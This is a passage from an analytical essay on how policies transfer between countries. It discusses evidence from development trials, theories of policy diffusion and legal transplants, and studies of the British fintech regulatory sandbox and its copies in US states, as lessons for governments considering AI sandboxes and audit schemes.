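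In *Context Matters for Size* (2014), Pritchett and Sandefur show that crude estimates of the same programme's effect vary widely from country to country. Anyone who applies one trial's result everywhere has to assume that the true effect is constant and that bias in the estimates causes all of this variation, an assumption people seldom defend. They also found that in important cases the effect varied more with a country's economy or institutions than with individuals' traits, and a single trial cannot measure that kind of variation.

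Mary Ann Bates and Rachel Glennerster, who worked at J-PAL, an MIT research centre that runs and promotes randomised trials, reply to this argument in *The Generalizability Puzzle* (2017). They think that relying mainly on local studies wastes good evidence, because the mechanism behind a result often works elsewhere even when the programme does not. In rural India, offering parents a kilogram of lentils at each vaccination visit, and a set of plates at the end, helped to raise full immunisation to 39%, compared with 6% in villages without the scheme. Parents in another country may not want lentils, but people in many places put off preventive health care, and trials in five countries found that small price cuts greatly increase demand for it.

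Given this mechanism, a country's vaccination pattern matters much more than its income or distance from India. The lentils should work where most children get a first vaccine but few complete the course, since that pattern suggests parents can reach a clinic and have no strong objection to vaccines.

Bates and Glennerster used this reasoning when Rwanda's government asked about a Kenyan programme. In Kenya, teenagers watched a short video and learned that older men were more likely to have HIV, and pregnancies with older men fell by more than 60% among the girls. The programme could only work this way if girls didn't already know the risk. A two-week survey found that most Rwandan girls did know it, and that they greatly overestimated how many men had HIV. Only 1.7% of Rwandan men aged 25 to 29 were infected, compared with 28% in the Kenyan district. Accurate figures might have made the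 girls less careful, so J-PAL advised against the programme, though Bates and Glennerster admit that it could still have worked.

### Both arguments applied to the three cases

Pritchett and Sandefur's argument is about programmes that already exist in the host country. Nobody had run the nutrition project in Bangladesh before, so there was no local estimate to prefer over foreign ones. Once the project began, the local evidence was misleading for years because the project's monitoring showed large improvements but had no comparison group. Pritchett and Sandefur have better studies in mind, but most governments have only routine monitoring.

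The graduation trials give mixed support for relying on local evidence. In Bangladesh, earlier studies without random assignment had found effects similar to those in a later randomised trial. In India, however, an older government scheme to help the poor acquire assets had a reputation for bad targeting and poor results, and an official who relied on that reputation would have turned down the graduation programme with the best return of the six.

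Foreign trials predicted the direction of the graduation programme's effect well but its size badly. At a 5% discount rate, the average ratio of benefits to costs in the other five countries was 2.30 for Honduras, where the actual ratio was −1.98, and 1.04 for India, where it was 4.33. An official using these averages would have expected benefits to exceed costs in all six countries, and would have been right in five.

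The project in Bangladesh relied on mothers acting on what they learned. Bates and Glennerster's approach would have led officials to question whether they would, which a short survey on who bought and shared out the food could have helped answer. This is easier to see now than in 1995, when officials would have had to choose which of several assumptions to check. The later trial that included relatives suggests that counselling could work in Bangladesh in a changed form, as Bates and Glennerster would expect.

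Kenya is the hardest case for both arguments. The trial in western Kenya was both local and rigorous, yet it did not predict what the ministry would achieve, so evidence is "local" in the useful sense only if it comes from the same kind of organisation that will run the programme. The mechanism worked in India and in both Kenyan schemes that NGOs ran. Bates and Glennerster ask whether a government can implement a programme well, but they hold that the original finding may still generalise when local implementation fails. It is hard to separate the mechanism from its implementation in Kenya, because the incentive was the teachers' belief that they could lose their jobs, and the ministry's involvement weakened that belief. The union was also reacting to the national programme, so a small pilot before the expansion could not have revealed its reaction.

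Most governments considering their first AI sandbox or audit scheme have no local programme to study, as was the case in Bangladesh. But they can spend a few weeks finding out whether the support factors exist, as J-PAL did in Rwanda. For example, they can ask investors whether a regulator's approval would affect their decisions, or ask companies what they think would happen to them after a bad audit.

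## Why governments copy each other and what they take

Many governments borrow a measure without checking for support factors, though the check can take as little as two weeks, as J-PAL's survey in Rwanda did. One explanation from research on policy transfer is that governments borrow for several reasons, and only some of these lead officials to ask whether the measure works. The reason for borrowing also determines how much other governments can infer from the decision to adopt.

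### What borrowers take

Rose (1991), in *What is Lesson-Drawing?*, asked when a programme that works in one place can transfer to another. Officials normally search for new ideas only when they become dissatisfied with what they have, and they look first at places that feel close to them or that experts they know recommend. A careful official then works out why the foreign programme succeeds, which is where Cartwright and Hardie's search for support factors belongs, and forecasts what it would do at home. The search can go wrong at the start because closeness is subjective. Britain and Germany would seem close to most officials, even though their regulators have different mandates.

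Dolowitz and Marsh (2000), in *Learning from abroad*, widened the subject to every case in which one government uses knowledge about another's policies, institutions or ideas, including cases where someone obliges it to. They distinguish four degrees of transfer:

- Copying means taking the whole measure, as a city would if it adopted another city's algorithm register with the same fields and the same rules for filling them in.
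- Emulation means taking the idea and leaving the details. The sandbox of Norway's data protection authority resembles the British one in that firms work through a new product with the regulator, but it offers no relief from the rules.
- Combination means mixing measures from several places, such as a British-style sandbox with another country's free computing power for start-ups.
- Inspiration means that a foreign measure prompts a change but contributes little to the result. Germany's supervisors considered a sandbox and ended up with a contact point for firms' questions.

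The more a host country departs from the original measure, the less the source country's evidence applies. The British funding estimate provides little evidence about a scheme like Norway's and none about a contact point.

Dolowitz and Marsh identify three ways copying a policy can fail. One is uninformed transfer, where the host country knows too little about how the measure works in the source country. For example, a ministry might hear that Norway's AI sandbox is a success, assume that firms joined to escape legal requirements, and spend a year getting parliament to pass exemption powers that the Norwegian scheme never used.

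A transfer is incomplete if the country copying a measure leaves out something that made it work. A country might copy a law on AI audits, with the same tests and deadlines, but give no agency the staff to read the reports. Similarly, Kenya's education ministry copied World Vision's contracts for teachers, but its teachers did not believe that their jobs depended on performance.

In an inappropriate transfer, a government copies a measure that doesn't suit the place it is brought to. A government with a weak press and no independent auditor could copy a good algorithm register perfectly and gain very little, because hardly anyone would read it. Bangladesh's nutrition project probably failed in this way.

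The border between an incomplete and an inappropriate transfer is blurry. If a host copies a sandbox but its investors don't trust the regulator, the transfer is incomplete if that trust counts as part of the sandbox and inappropriate if it counts as part of the setting. The distinction is still useful because a host can often add a missing part, such as staff for the audit agency, but usually has to redesign a measure that doesn't suit the setting.

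### Learning, competition, imitation and coercion

In all of these failures, the host government is assumed to have wanted the measure to work. Whether it did depends on why it borrowed the measure. In *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, Shipan and Volden (2008) tried to separate four reasons for copying a policy. The reasons are hard to tell apart from outside because each typically makes a government more likely to adopt a policy once its neighbours have. They studied three types of anti-smoking policy in the 675 largest US cities between 1975 and 2000.

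Officials learn from another government when they judge whether its policy succeeded. They compete when they consider what they stand to gain or lose economically from neighbours' choices, as when a city fears that a smoking ban will send diners to the next town. They imitate when they copy another government to look like it, and they are coerced when a more powerful government pushes them. Shipan and Volden illustrate the difference between learning and imitation with children. A child who sees someone burned by a hot stove and keeps away has learned about stoves. A child who jumps off the garage roof because an older brother did is only trying to be like him.

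The data supported all four mechanisms. Cities were more likely to adopt a policy if it was widespread among other cities in their state (learning) or if the nearest larger city had it (imitation). The effect of imitation was short-lived. Larger cities were better at learning, less worried about losing business to their neighbours and less inclined to imitate.

If countries behave like cities, small states with few AI specialists are the most likely to imitate, and they are also the ones that can least afford a mistake. That is a guess, since a city in a federal system is in a different position from a sovereign country. But researchers who study countries use much the same list of mechanisms. Kuokštis (2026), in *The Political Economy of Fintech*, applies it to financial technology and expects foreign examples to have an especially strong influence there, because the field is uncertain and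 changes fast. AI has both features. (Kuokštis calls imitation "emulation", which in Dolowitz and Marsh's list means something else.)

The EU's legal duty on member states to open AI sandboxes is a mild form of coercion, since their own governments helped to write it. In May 2026 still only one of the 27 member states had an operational sandbox, according to The Regulatory Review. More may follow, and governments' reasons for having them may change. Morin and Gold (2014), in *An Integrated Model of Legal Transplantation*, studied how developing countries adopted foreign rules on intellectual property that went against their own interests. Coercion tended to start the process, but it faded over time and other mechanisms largely replaced it. A sandbox that a member state opens in 2027 only because it must could therefore survive for other reasons, such as officials' contact with colleagues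 abroad.

### Whether a legal rule can move

Lawyers have long disagreed about whether a country that copies a rule word for word gets the same rule. The legal historian Alan Watson argued in *Legal Transplants* (1974) that rules move easily, even between very different societies. Much of his evidence came from Roman law, which European countries adopted centuries after the society that made it had disappeared. He reasoned that if a Roman rule about sales could serve early modern merchants, a rule can't depend very closely on the society it came from.

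Pierre Legrand argued in *The Impossibility of "Legal Transplants"* (1997) that a rule consists of its words and the meaning that lawyers and judges give them. On his view, a country that copies the words ends up with a different rule, because its judges read them in light of their own training and assumptions.

Gunther Teubner disagreed with both in *Legal Irritants* (1998). An EU directive had brought the continental principle of "good faith" in contracts into British law, which had no general rule of that kind. Teubner expected the principle to disturb the rules around it and set off a series of changes, in British contract law and in the principle itself. British courts would neither reject it nor apply it as German courts do, and the result would be new to both countries.

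Suppose a country setting up its own AI sandbox copied the letter in which the FCA promises to take no enforcement action over a test. A follower of Watson would expect the letter to work once a statute allowed it. A follower of Legrand would point out that British firms trust such a letter because of how British regulators and courts behave, and that it means little where a prosecutor can ignore it. A follower of Teubner would expect that the first time a firm relied on the letter and a customer sued, the courts would have to decide how far any regulator may promise not to apply the law. Their answer would affect regulators that had nothing to do with AI.

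### How 49 countries received their law

The dispute is partly about facts, and *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect* (Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard, 2001) provides some. Earlier economists had found that countries with English-style common law protect investors better on paper than countries with French- or German-style codes, and some readers concluded that poor countries should import common law. Berkowitz and colleagues tested whether a country's legal family mattered more than how the country received its law.

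They classed ten of the same 49 countries as origins, which had developed their legal systems mostly by themselves. The other 39 had imported theirs, mainly in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. They called 11 of the importers "receptive" because these countries had adapted the law to local conditions or had populations that already knew its basic principles. The other 28 were "unreceptive".

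Japan introduced elements of Western law gradually through its courts from the 1870s, drafted codes on the French model, and then changed to a mainly German model that left room for local custom. Colombia, by contrast, took over the Spanish commercial code of 1829 almost blindly. Its lawmakers did drop a rule that companies needed state approval, but there is no record of why. Colombia adopted the rule at the end of the century, after most other countries had relaxed it. Changing an imported law therefore counts as adapting it only if somebody made an informed choice.

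The outcome was "legality", an index for 1980 to 1995 that combines ratings of the courts, the rule of law, corruption, and the risks that a government breaks contracts or seizes property. Unreceptive transplants scored about 0.7 standard deviations lower than otherwise similar countries, while the scores of receptive transplants were indistinguishable from those of origins. French law was associated with a score about 0.5 standard deviations lower. With different ratings for 1997–98, the gap for unreceptive transplants grew to 0.87 and the gap for French law shrank to 0.35.

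Berkowitz and colleagues found that the way a country received its law had no direct effect on its income. Their model links the two only through legality:

effect on log income = 0.329 × (−3.017) ≈ −1

The first number is the increase in the natural log of income per point of legality, and the second is the number of points of legality that an unreceptive transplant loses. A fall of 1 in log income means an income about 63% lower. Colombia's income per person was $1,400 in 1994, and the model implies it would have been roughly $3,785 if Colombia had received its law as Japan did.

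That estimate for Colombia is hard to believe as a forecast. Berkowitz and colleagues chose which countries to count as receptive, though they got similar results when they recoded the doubtful cases. A deeper problem is that the category includes colonies such as Australia, where the population "knew" English law because English settlers had taken the land from the people who lived there. Those settlers also brought money, education and political connections, which could explain good courts just as well. Membership of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, had a larger effect than reception in the model, and only four of the 28 unreceptive countries were members. With 49 countries, it is nearly impossible to separate the effect of reception from the effects of wealth and history.

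A more robust result is that the quality of the written rules protecting shareholders and creditors hardly differed between origin countries, receptive transplants and unreceptive transplants, with 19 of 22 comparisons showing no significant difference. The unreceptive countries' laws looked about as good as the others', but their institutions worked much worse. Watson is right that rules move between countries, since 39 of the 49 imported theirs, and the success of the receptive transplants counts against Legrand's claim that only words can move.

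Berkowitz and colleagues suggest borrowing from a country with a similar legal heritage, or spending heavily on information and training before adopting the law. For an AI audit law, the second option would mean teaching judges, company lawyers and auditors what the foreign terms mean before the law takes effect.

### Symbolic adoption

Symbolic adoption means copying the form of an institution without the capacity or intent to make it work. Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock, who study why reforms in developing countries fail, call it "isomorphic mimicry" and compare it to a harmless snake with the colours of a venomous one. Berkowitz and colleagues write that by about 2000 Russia had imported the most sophisticated company law in the former Soviet region, yet shareholders' rights were systematically violated.

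Governments copy the form of other countries' institutions because outsiders reward it. Donors, investors and international organisations can see whether a country has an anti-corruption agency more easily than whether the agency catches anyone. An official who copies the form gets credit at once, while one who spends years building a working agency may get none. The reform also eases pressure on the government, since the country appears to have dealt with the problem.

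Regulatory sandboxes are well suited to being copied for appearances, because a government can benefit from announcing one even if no firm ever tests anything in it. According to *Choosing Not to Experiment* (2026), people widely take a sandbox as a sign that financial regulation is modern and friendly to innovation. *Open for Business*, a study of how fintech sandboxes spread, treats them partly as rhetoric. It traces the arguments for them through news articles, policy documents and political speeches, and examines in detail how three countries justified having one.

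Firms can also gain from appearances. Kuokštis describes critics who say that sandboxes allow "riskwashing", in which a regulator's superficial checks make a firm's product seem less risky. An AI company that left a sandbox with a regulator's name attached to its product could win customers even if nobody had tested the product properly. The sandbox would then be worse than having none, because buyers would be less careful.

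Intent is difficult to establish from outside. A sandbox that does little because the ministry running it is cynical may look the same as one that does little because an honest regulator has only two employees. Marcelin repeats the World Bank's warning that extra administrative work and a lack of resources could outweigh a sandbox's benefits, which can happen without any cynicism. Whatever the motive, a foreign government thinking of copying the scheme needs to know whether firms applied, how many staff worked on their cases, and whether the regulator ever refused a product or changed a rule as a result.

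Symbolic adoption can still be useful, since an empty scheme may give a later, more serious minister a legal basis and a budget line to build on. But ideas spread much more easily than working institutions. *Transfer and translation of policy* (2012) observes that ideas and information pass between countries quickly and often, but less often shape how a country is governed.

### Why the number of adopters is weak evidence

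Kuokštis writes that more than 50 jurisdictions copied the British fintech sandbox. Wide adoption doesn't by itself show that a policy works. Shipan and Volden note that when success is hard to measure, policymakers treat a policy as successful if many places adopt it and few abandon it. They used wide adoption to measure learning in their own study, but defended this by pointing out that cities rarely repealed anti-smoking laws and that separate research had shown the laws to work. Without that research, they say, it would be harder to tell what cities were learning from each other. There is little such research on AI sandboxes, registers and audit schemes.

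The number of adopters is only informative if they decided independently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a measure has an even chance of being worthwhile, and that a government which studies it carefully adopts it 70% of the time if it is worthwhile and 30% of the time if it isn't. If ten governments each study it and seven adopt it, the odds that it is worthwhile are

(0.7 ÷ 0.3)^(7 − 3) ≈ 30 to 1

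Now suppose only one government studied the measure and adopted it, six copied that government without studying the measure themselves, and three stayed out because their law didn't allow it. The odds are 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.3 to 1. An observer who only counts adopters sees seven out of ten in both cases.

The fintech sandboxes were closer to the second case. Most of these governments opened their sandboxes before Cornelli and colleagues published their evaluation, so they cannot have been responding to its result. They may have had other evidence, such as conversations with British officials, but much of it would have come from the same few people.

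A low rate of abandonment doesn't show that the measures work either. Governments tend to drop measures that cost a lot or annoy someone. A regulatory sandbox that nobody applies to does neither, so it can stay open. We learn more when a government ends a measure after a serious trial or explains why it decided not to adopt one.

### Who adopts sandboxes

Two recent studies of fintech sandboxes in Europe suggest that whether a government adopts one is only weakly related to whether local conditions suit a sandbox. Adoption therefore may not show where officials expected a sandbox to work.

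Raudla, Juuse and colleagues (2025), in *To sandbox or not to sandbox?*, compared Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, small neighbours whose similar recent history makes it easier to trace why their choices differed. Lithuania opened a sandbox in 2018 and Latvia in 2021. Estonia did some planning with the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, then decided against one. Raudla and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to "policy entrepreneurs" (influential people who push an idea), other countries' examples, and what officials believed about their legal limits and their regulators' capacity.

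Beliefs about legal limits can be wrong, and people who push an idea change jobs. An outsider can learn little from those beliefs or those people about whether a sandbox would help firms or consumers in that country.

Raudla, Juuse and colleagues (2024), in *Drivers of FinTech policy evolution*, examined the three countries' fintech policies more broadly. Kuokštis, who worked on both studies, summarises the results. Lithuania's central bank also supervised the financial sector and could promote fintech on its own initiative, whereas Estonia split central banking and supervision between two bodies. Past scandals made Estonian and Latvian officials cautious. Estonia had also encouraged cryptocurrency firms early on, and so many came that they overwhelmed its regulators, who then cracked down. Estonia's crackdown is an example of learning in Shipan and Volden's sense, though from the country's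 own history and not from abroad.

Estonia's decision was not final for other sectors. In 2026 its economy minister, Erkki Keldo, presented a sandbox framework based on legal exemptions at a start-up conference in Tallinn, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Estonia Opens Latitude59 with Sandbox Framework for Legal Exemptions*. Keldo described it as different from the many sandboxes already running elsewhere.

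Three countries are too few to show whether these explanations hold more widely. *Choosing Not to Experiment* covers all 30 countries in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). It counts a scheme as a sandbox only if firms test products live under supervision, which excludes advice programmes, statutory exemptions and contact points. Eleven of the 30 countries had a sandbox.

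The study uses qualitative comparative analysis, in which the researcher marks each country as having or lacking each of several conditions and groups countries with the same pattern. A condition is necessary if every country with a sandbox has it, and sufficient if every country that has it also has a sandbox. No condition came close to being either. Latvia and Lithuania were the only adopters that shared a pattern with each other. Six of the 11 adopters had the same pattern as countries without a sandbox.

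For those six, nothing the study measured could have predicted the decision. Something unmeasured must have made the difference, plausibly a determined official, as in the Baltic states, or chance. The method also codes each condition as yes or no, so two countries with the same pattern may differ a good deal in degree.

Countries' decisions not to adopt a sandbox were easier to explain, and were often a response to local conditions, as they were for Germany's supervisors. Typically these countries already had another way of helping innovative firms, or lacked the administrative conditions to support a sandbox.

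A government that wants to learn from the sandbox countries should probably assume that their schemes had unusually committed people behind them, which would be a form of Allcott's site selection bias.

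## The British financial sandbox and its copies

A country that copies a foreign sandbox cannot import the committed people behind it, but it can find out what else the scheme depended on. The British sandbox offers the most evidence because two teams of economists have measured its effect on participating firms, though they disagree about the result.

### From application to exit

A firm applies through an online form. Staff decide within two or three weeks whether the application can go further, and a panel of senior decision-makers then takes eight to twelve weeks to accept or reject it, according to the FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox*. The product must be genuinely new, benefit consumers and be ready to try out. The firm must also show that it needs the regulator's help. A firm whose product fits easily under existing rules can apply for a licence instead.

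An accepted firm gets a case officer, who spends about four weeks helping it prepare. If the product involves a regulated activity, the firm needs a licence before testing starts, and the FCA issues one with limits, such as a cap on the number of customers. The test usually lasts about six months. The firm then has three months to submit a report, and if the test went well it can ask the FCA to lift the limits.

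Exemptions play a smaller part in the British sandbox than its name suggests. The FCA's 2022 guide for applicants calls it "not a regulatory exempt space". Waivers and no-enforcement letters exist, but a firm that needs a licence must still get a full one and pay the standard fee. In return it gets a supervised route into the whole British market, because the regulator that supervises the test also grants the licence.

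### What happened to the firms

Five groups of firms, called cohorts, entered the sandbox between November 2016 and April 2019. Cornelli and colleagues count 118 firms accepted out of 375 applicants. The FCA (2026), answering a freedom of information request, gave the number accepted as 131. It publishes a firm's name only when the firm starts testing, so the other 13 were probably accepted but never started testing.

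*The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the Fintech Industry* (Goo and Heo, 2020) cites an industry estimate that fintech firms' average investment rose 6.6 times after they left the sandbox. This before-and-after figure doesn't show how much the sandbox helped, because start-ups that survive tend to raise more in each funding round whether or not a regulator has helped them.

The FCA does not publish the names of firms that applied and just missed out, so Cornelli and colleagues could not use them as the comparison group. They instead compared firms that had already entered the sandbox with firms that would enter later. In the spring of 2017, for example, the first cohort had entered several months earlier, while the third had not yet entered. Every firm in the comparison eventually passed the same selection, so early and late entrants should be of similar quality. The method works if both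 groups' fundraising would have followed the same trend without the sandbox. The trends did not visibly differ before entry, and firms in different cohorts were of similar age.

Cornelli and colleagues excluded firms with incomplete records and large companies such as HSBC, leaving 56 firms. Entering the sandbox increased a firm's chance of raising capital in a given quarter by 3.1 percentage points, compared with an average of 6.1%. The 15% increase in capital over the two years after entry is about $700,000 for a deal of average size. A second comparison, of 54 sandbox firms with 158 similar fintech firms that never entered, gave an increase of 15.1%.

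The 15% needs some care. In most quarters most of these firms raise nothing, and no percentage can describe a rise from nothing to something. Cornelli and colleagues dealt with this by adding 1 to every amount and taking the logarithm, but the answer then depends on the unit. A firm that goes from zero to $1 million shows a rise of

ln(1 + 1) ≈ 0.69 if the data are in millions of dollars

ln(1 + 1,000,000) ≈ 13.8 if the data are in dollars

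They report an effect of similar size from a method using the raw amounts, which is reassuring. But the rise in the chance of raising money is easier to interpret, so a foreign official would do better to quote that.

Sandbox firms also survived more often, with about 75% still operating in early 2022, compared with about 60% of similar firms outside the sandbox. This comparison is weaker than the one between early and late cohorts, because the FCA picks firms that have a working product and a clear benefit to consumers, and such firms would probably outlive the others anyway. The FCA's *What we're learning from firms engaging with our innovation services* (2026) reports that around 71% of past participants were still active in September 2026. The FCA calls this figure preliminary. It has no comparison group, and it mixes firms that finished testing nine years ago with recent ones.

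### Why investors might have paid more

To work out how the sandbox helped, Cornelli and colleagues looked at which firms gained most. If investors learn something from the regulator's vetting that they could not easily find out themselves, the gain should be largest where investors know least. The results fit this explanation. Firms under four years old gained, while the effect mostly vanished for older ones. Money from foreign investors rose by 4.3%, against 3.2% from British investors, and money from investors new to the firm rose by 4.1%, against 2.5% from previous backers.

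Part of the benefit may also come from the case officer's free help with the rules. Firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law, and so presumably needed less help, gained about half as much as the rest.

Some sandbox firms may have raised money simply because they were about to launch and the regulator required it. Under the FCA's guide, firms do not need their capital in place when they apply, but must have it before final authorisation. Firms outside the sandbox face the same requirement, but fewer of them may have been at that stage. This cannot explain why foreign investors responded more than British ones, but it could explain much of the increase that the two groups share, which is the larger part.

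The vetting and the advice may both matter, so a host country should look for the support factors of each. Vetting needs investors who trust the regulator, and advice needs staff who know the rules. The British results suggest two more support factors, foreign investors and laws difficult enough that start-ups want help with them. The FCA discourages firms from applying for the sake of the vetting, and warns applicants against "seeking endorsement rather than regulatory engagement".

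Cornelli and colleagues stress that firms did not enter the sandbox at random. Comparing early with late cohorts removes lasting differences between firms, but each firm still chose when to apply. The FCA expects applicants to have built a version of the product and hired a core team, and start-ups look for investors at the same stage. A firm might even have delayed a funding round until it was admitted. The funding gain was strongest in the first year and faded after about two, which is equally consistent with admission reassuring investors and with firms postponing their funding rounds.

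### A study that found no gain after entry

*The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) studied the same five cohorts and reached a different conclusion. It included only start-ups no more than seven years old at entry and matched each with another start-up founded in the same year and industry, which left 38 pairs with fundraising data. The sandbox firms raised money in 17.4% of quarters, compared with 12.8% for the matched firms, but their rate was 19.6% before entry and 16.2% afterwards. They also had about twice as many employees as the matched firms, but their workforces did not grow significantly after entry.

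Hellmann and colleagues conclude that the sandbox mainly screens, meaning that the firms that apply and get in were already better. They again found no gain when they compared early sandbox entrants with later ones, as Cornelli and colleagues had done.

Part of the disagreement may come from the statistical models. Hellmann and colleagues point out that they only adjusted for a firm's age and location, whereas Cornelli and colleagues let the effect of the sandbox vary with those traits. The data differ too. Cornelli and colleagues' firms raised money in about 6% of quarters, and Hellmann and colleagues' sandbox firms in about 17%. The samples cover different years around entry, which explains some of this gap, but the databases probably also miss different deals. If a database is more likely to record a firm's deals once the FCA has published the firm's name, some of the measured gain reflects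 better record-keeping rather than more fundraising.

The two results are also closer than they look. Hellmann and colleagues estimate that entry lowered the chance of raising money in a quarter by 1.4 percentage points, but with only 38 pairs the margin of error runs from a fall of about 8 points to a rise of about 6. Cornelli and colleagues' estimated rise of 3.1 points is well inside that range. A cautious reader would put the gain to a participating firm between nothing and the 15% that the FCA's imitators hoped for, without much confidence about where.

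Hellmann and colleagues found a benefit to other firms. When a firm entered the sandbox, more start-ups appeared in its industry two to three quarters later, and more of those outside the sandbox raised money a year later. This may be because the FCA's answer to one firm's legal question shows other firms what the regulator will accept. The evidence is thin because they tested nine time lags for each outcome and found a clear effect at only a few, a pattern that chance can produce. If the effect is real, a host country could gain from a sandbox even if the participants gain nothing, but only where there are other start-ups to copy them.

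### A harder sandbox to get into

Both studies describe a sandbox that has since changed. The FCA stopped using cohorts after 2021 and now takes applications all year. In the year to March 2026 it received 142 applications, up from 52 the year before. It accepted 14 of them, or 10%, compared with 35% in the first five cohorts. The FCA's *Theme 4*, a page of performance figures, reports that 59% of declined applications failed because the firm did not need support and 58% because the product was not genuinely new; some failed on both counts. The FCA also now favours firms that can move quickly towards a full licence.

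About 70% of sandbox applications come from firms no more than two years old. Across the sandbox and the FCA's separate advice service, 37% of applications involve AI, up from 31% in 2025.

It is unclear whether these changes have made the effect larger or smaller. Young firms gained most in Cornelli and colleagues' data, so the average gain may have grown. Admission may also impress investors more now that only one applicant in ten gets a place. But tougher selection makes it even harder to tell whether the sandbox helped a firm or the firm was already strong. No one has evaluated the sandbox in its 2026 form, so a government that copies that version will have no direct evidence of its effect.

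### Comparing countries that did and did not open one

If the sandbox helps whole industries, the effect should show up in national figures. *Funding for fintechs* (2021), published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, reports that fintech investment nearly quadrupled as a share of GDP in the three years after a country opened a sandbox. After adjustment for the country's level of development and other economic conditions, investment was about 75% higher after the opening than before, and the number of deals per head was almost a quarter higher.

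Much of the quadrupling would have happened anyway. Worldwide, the money raised by fintech firms grew by an average of 45% a year between 2010 and 2020, and three years at that rate gives

1.45³ ≈ 3.05

A country that simply kept up with the world would have roughly tripled its fintech investment, with or without a sandbox.

The adjusted figure of 75% is harder to dismiss, but it is too big to come from the firms in the sandbox. If each of the 118 British firms raised an extra $700,000, the total would be about $83 million. British fintech investment in 2019 was close to 2% of GDP, or roughly $50 billion, so that is less than 0.2% of one year's total. Almost all of a 75% rise would have to come from firms outside the sandbox, and Hellmann and colleagues' evidence that those firms benefited is far too weak to support an effect that large.

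The more likely explanation is that countries open sandboxes when their fintech industry is already taking off. Regulators usually consider one after start-ups begin offering products that the rules do not cover, and by then investors have noticed the start-ups too. Governments that want to attract fintech firms also tend to take other steps at the same time, such as simplifying licences and promoting the country abroad, so the sandbox's estimated effect includes the effects of those steps. Adjusting for a country's present wealth does not remove this problem, because officials and investors respond to how fast they expect the industry to grow.

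The kind of country also matters a great deal. In the BIS data, a country 20 places higher in a ranking of 68 countries by capacity for innovation had additional fintech investment equal to 80% of the average, about as large as the apparent effect of a sandbox.

Goo and Heo compared nine countries that adopted sandboxes early, including Britain, Singapore and Australia, with nine countries without sandboxes, including the United States, Germany and China. After the adopters opened or announced a sandbox, their total venture investment in fintech rose by an average of 37.7%, and the average size of an investment rose by 86.4%. Both increases were larger than in the other nine countries. The number of investments did not rise significantly.

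So investors made bigger deals, but there is no sign that more firms got money. If sandboxes had helped young firms find their first investors, the number of deals should have risen, as it did in Cornelli and colleagues' study. A few large deals can also change total investment noticeably in a country with a small industry. Goo and Heo adjusted for financial development and innovation, but with 18 countries they could not adjust for much else, and they acknowledge that other factors may have contributed.

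### Arizona, Wyoming and Hawaii

The American copies show more clearly what can go wrong, because the states share a currency, a federal government and much of their financial law. Arizona opened the first state sandbox in August 2018 under its attorney general. A firm could offer a product to up to 10,000 residents for two years without a state licence. Some protections still applied, including the state's consumer fraud law and its 36% interest cap on small loans.

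Few firms joined Arizona's sandbox. The Arizona Banker (2019) reported that the state had received 15 applications and admitted seven firms. By then the Arizona Attorney General's Office was calling it "the most active and successful regulatory sandbox in North America", which may well have been true. The Global Entrepreneurship Network's *Arizona’s fintech sandbox* reports that 13 firms had entered by March 2022 and two were still active.

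The numbers were mostly lower elsewhere. Ryan Nabil of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, collected them in his RealClearPolicy article *State Lawmakers Need to Make Regulatory Sandboxes a Success*.

| Sandbox | Opened | Participants | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | August 2018 | 13 by March 2022 | Global Entrepreneurship Network |
| Hawaii (digital currency) | March 2020 | 15 by early 2022 | RealClearPolicy |
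| Wyoming | January 2020 | 0 by November 2021 | RealClearPolicy |
| West Virginia | Law passed March 2020 | 1 by early 2022 | RealClearPolicy |
| Kentucky, Nevada and Utah | 2020 or earlier | 0 by early 2022 | RealClearPolicy |
| Federal consumer bureau (two schemes) | – | "several" by early 2022 | RealClearPolicy |

A common explanation is that a state can waive only its own rules. The National Law Review's *Arizona fintech sandbox begins accepting applications* notes that Arizona's scheme gave no relief from federal requirements. A firm that wants customers across the country also needs licences from most other states, so Arizona offered to lift one obligation among dozens, for two years and a limited number of customers.

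This cannot be the whole explanation, because federal law applied in Hawaii too, and its sandbox attracted more firms in less time than Arizona's even though Hawaii has about a fifth of the population. The difference was Hawaii's state licensing rule, which was so expensive to meet that cryptocurrency trading platforms had stayed away until the sandbox let them in.

River Financial, which runs an app for trading bitcoin, told a reporter for the Pew Charitable Trusts in 2021 that it probably could not have operated in Hawaii without the state's sandbox. At the time it was doing business legally in 35 states, including Arizona, Florida, Utah and Wyoming, whose sandboxes were open to applications but had no firms enrolled. Although the same federal law applied in all five states, River joined only Hawaii's sandbox, because only that one removed a real obstacle.

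This suggests that a waiver is worth roughly what the waived rule costs the firm, and that it brings in firms only when that cost is keeping them out. Many of the states that opened sandboxes already regulated finance lightly, so they had little to waive. In Louisiana, the sponsor of a sandbox bill could name only cryptocurrency as something it might bring to the state, and a fellow Republican pointed out that people could already buy it.

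Nabil instead blames rules that require a firm to have a physical presence in the state. Wyoming and West Virginia had such rules, while Hawaii and Arizona did not, and the numbers fit this explanation well. But a presence rule does not explain why Arizona's scheme drew so few firms, or why River ignored it. Both factors probably matter. Requiring an office puts firms off, but dropping the requirement helps only if the sandbox offers something worth applying for.

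Start-ups in most states could also avoid licensing more easily by selling their software to a bank that already had a licence. BrightFi, a firm in Arizona's sandbox, tested a phone app for people without bank accounts on a small group that included its own employees. It later gave up its plan to create an affordable bank and sold its technology to existing banks. Its chief technology officer said the introductions to banks and regulators had been very valuable, and the lighter rules mattered less. A state could offer such introductions without a sandbox law.

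The American sandboxes copied Britain's supervised trial, but they could not copy the Financial Conduct Authority's power to give a firm access to a national market, because in the United States that power is split between federal and state authorities. A firm leaves the British sandbox with a licence that can become a full one for the whole country. A firm in Arizona's sandbox can operate without a licence for two years, then needs one that covers only that state. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's scheme covers the whole country, but only for the federal consumer laws the bureau enforces, so participants still need state licences.

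For a host country, uptake is a poor measure of a sandbox's quality. Hawaii's high uptake is mainly evidence that the ordinary licence was a bad fit for these firms, a problem the state could have fixed by changing the licence.

### Poorer countries

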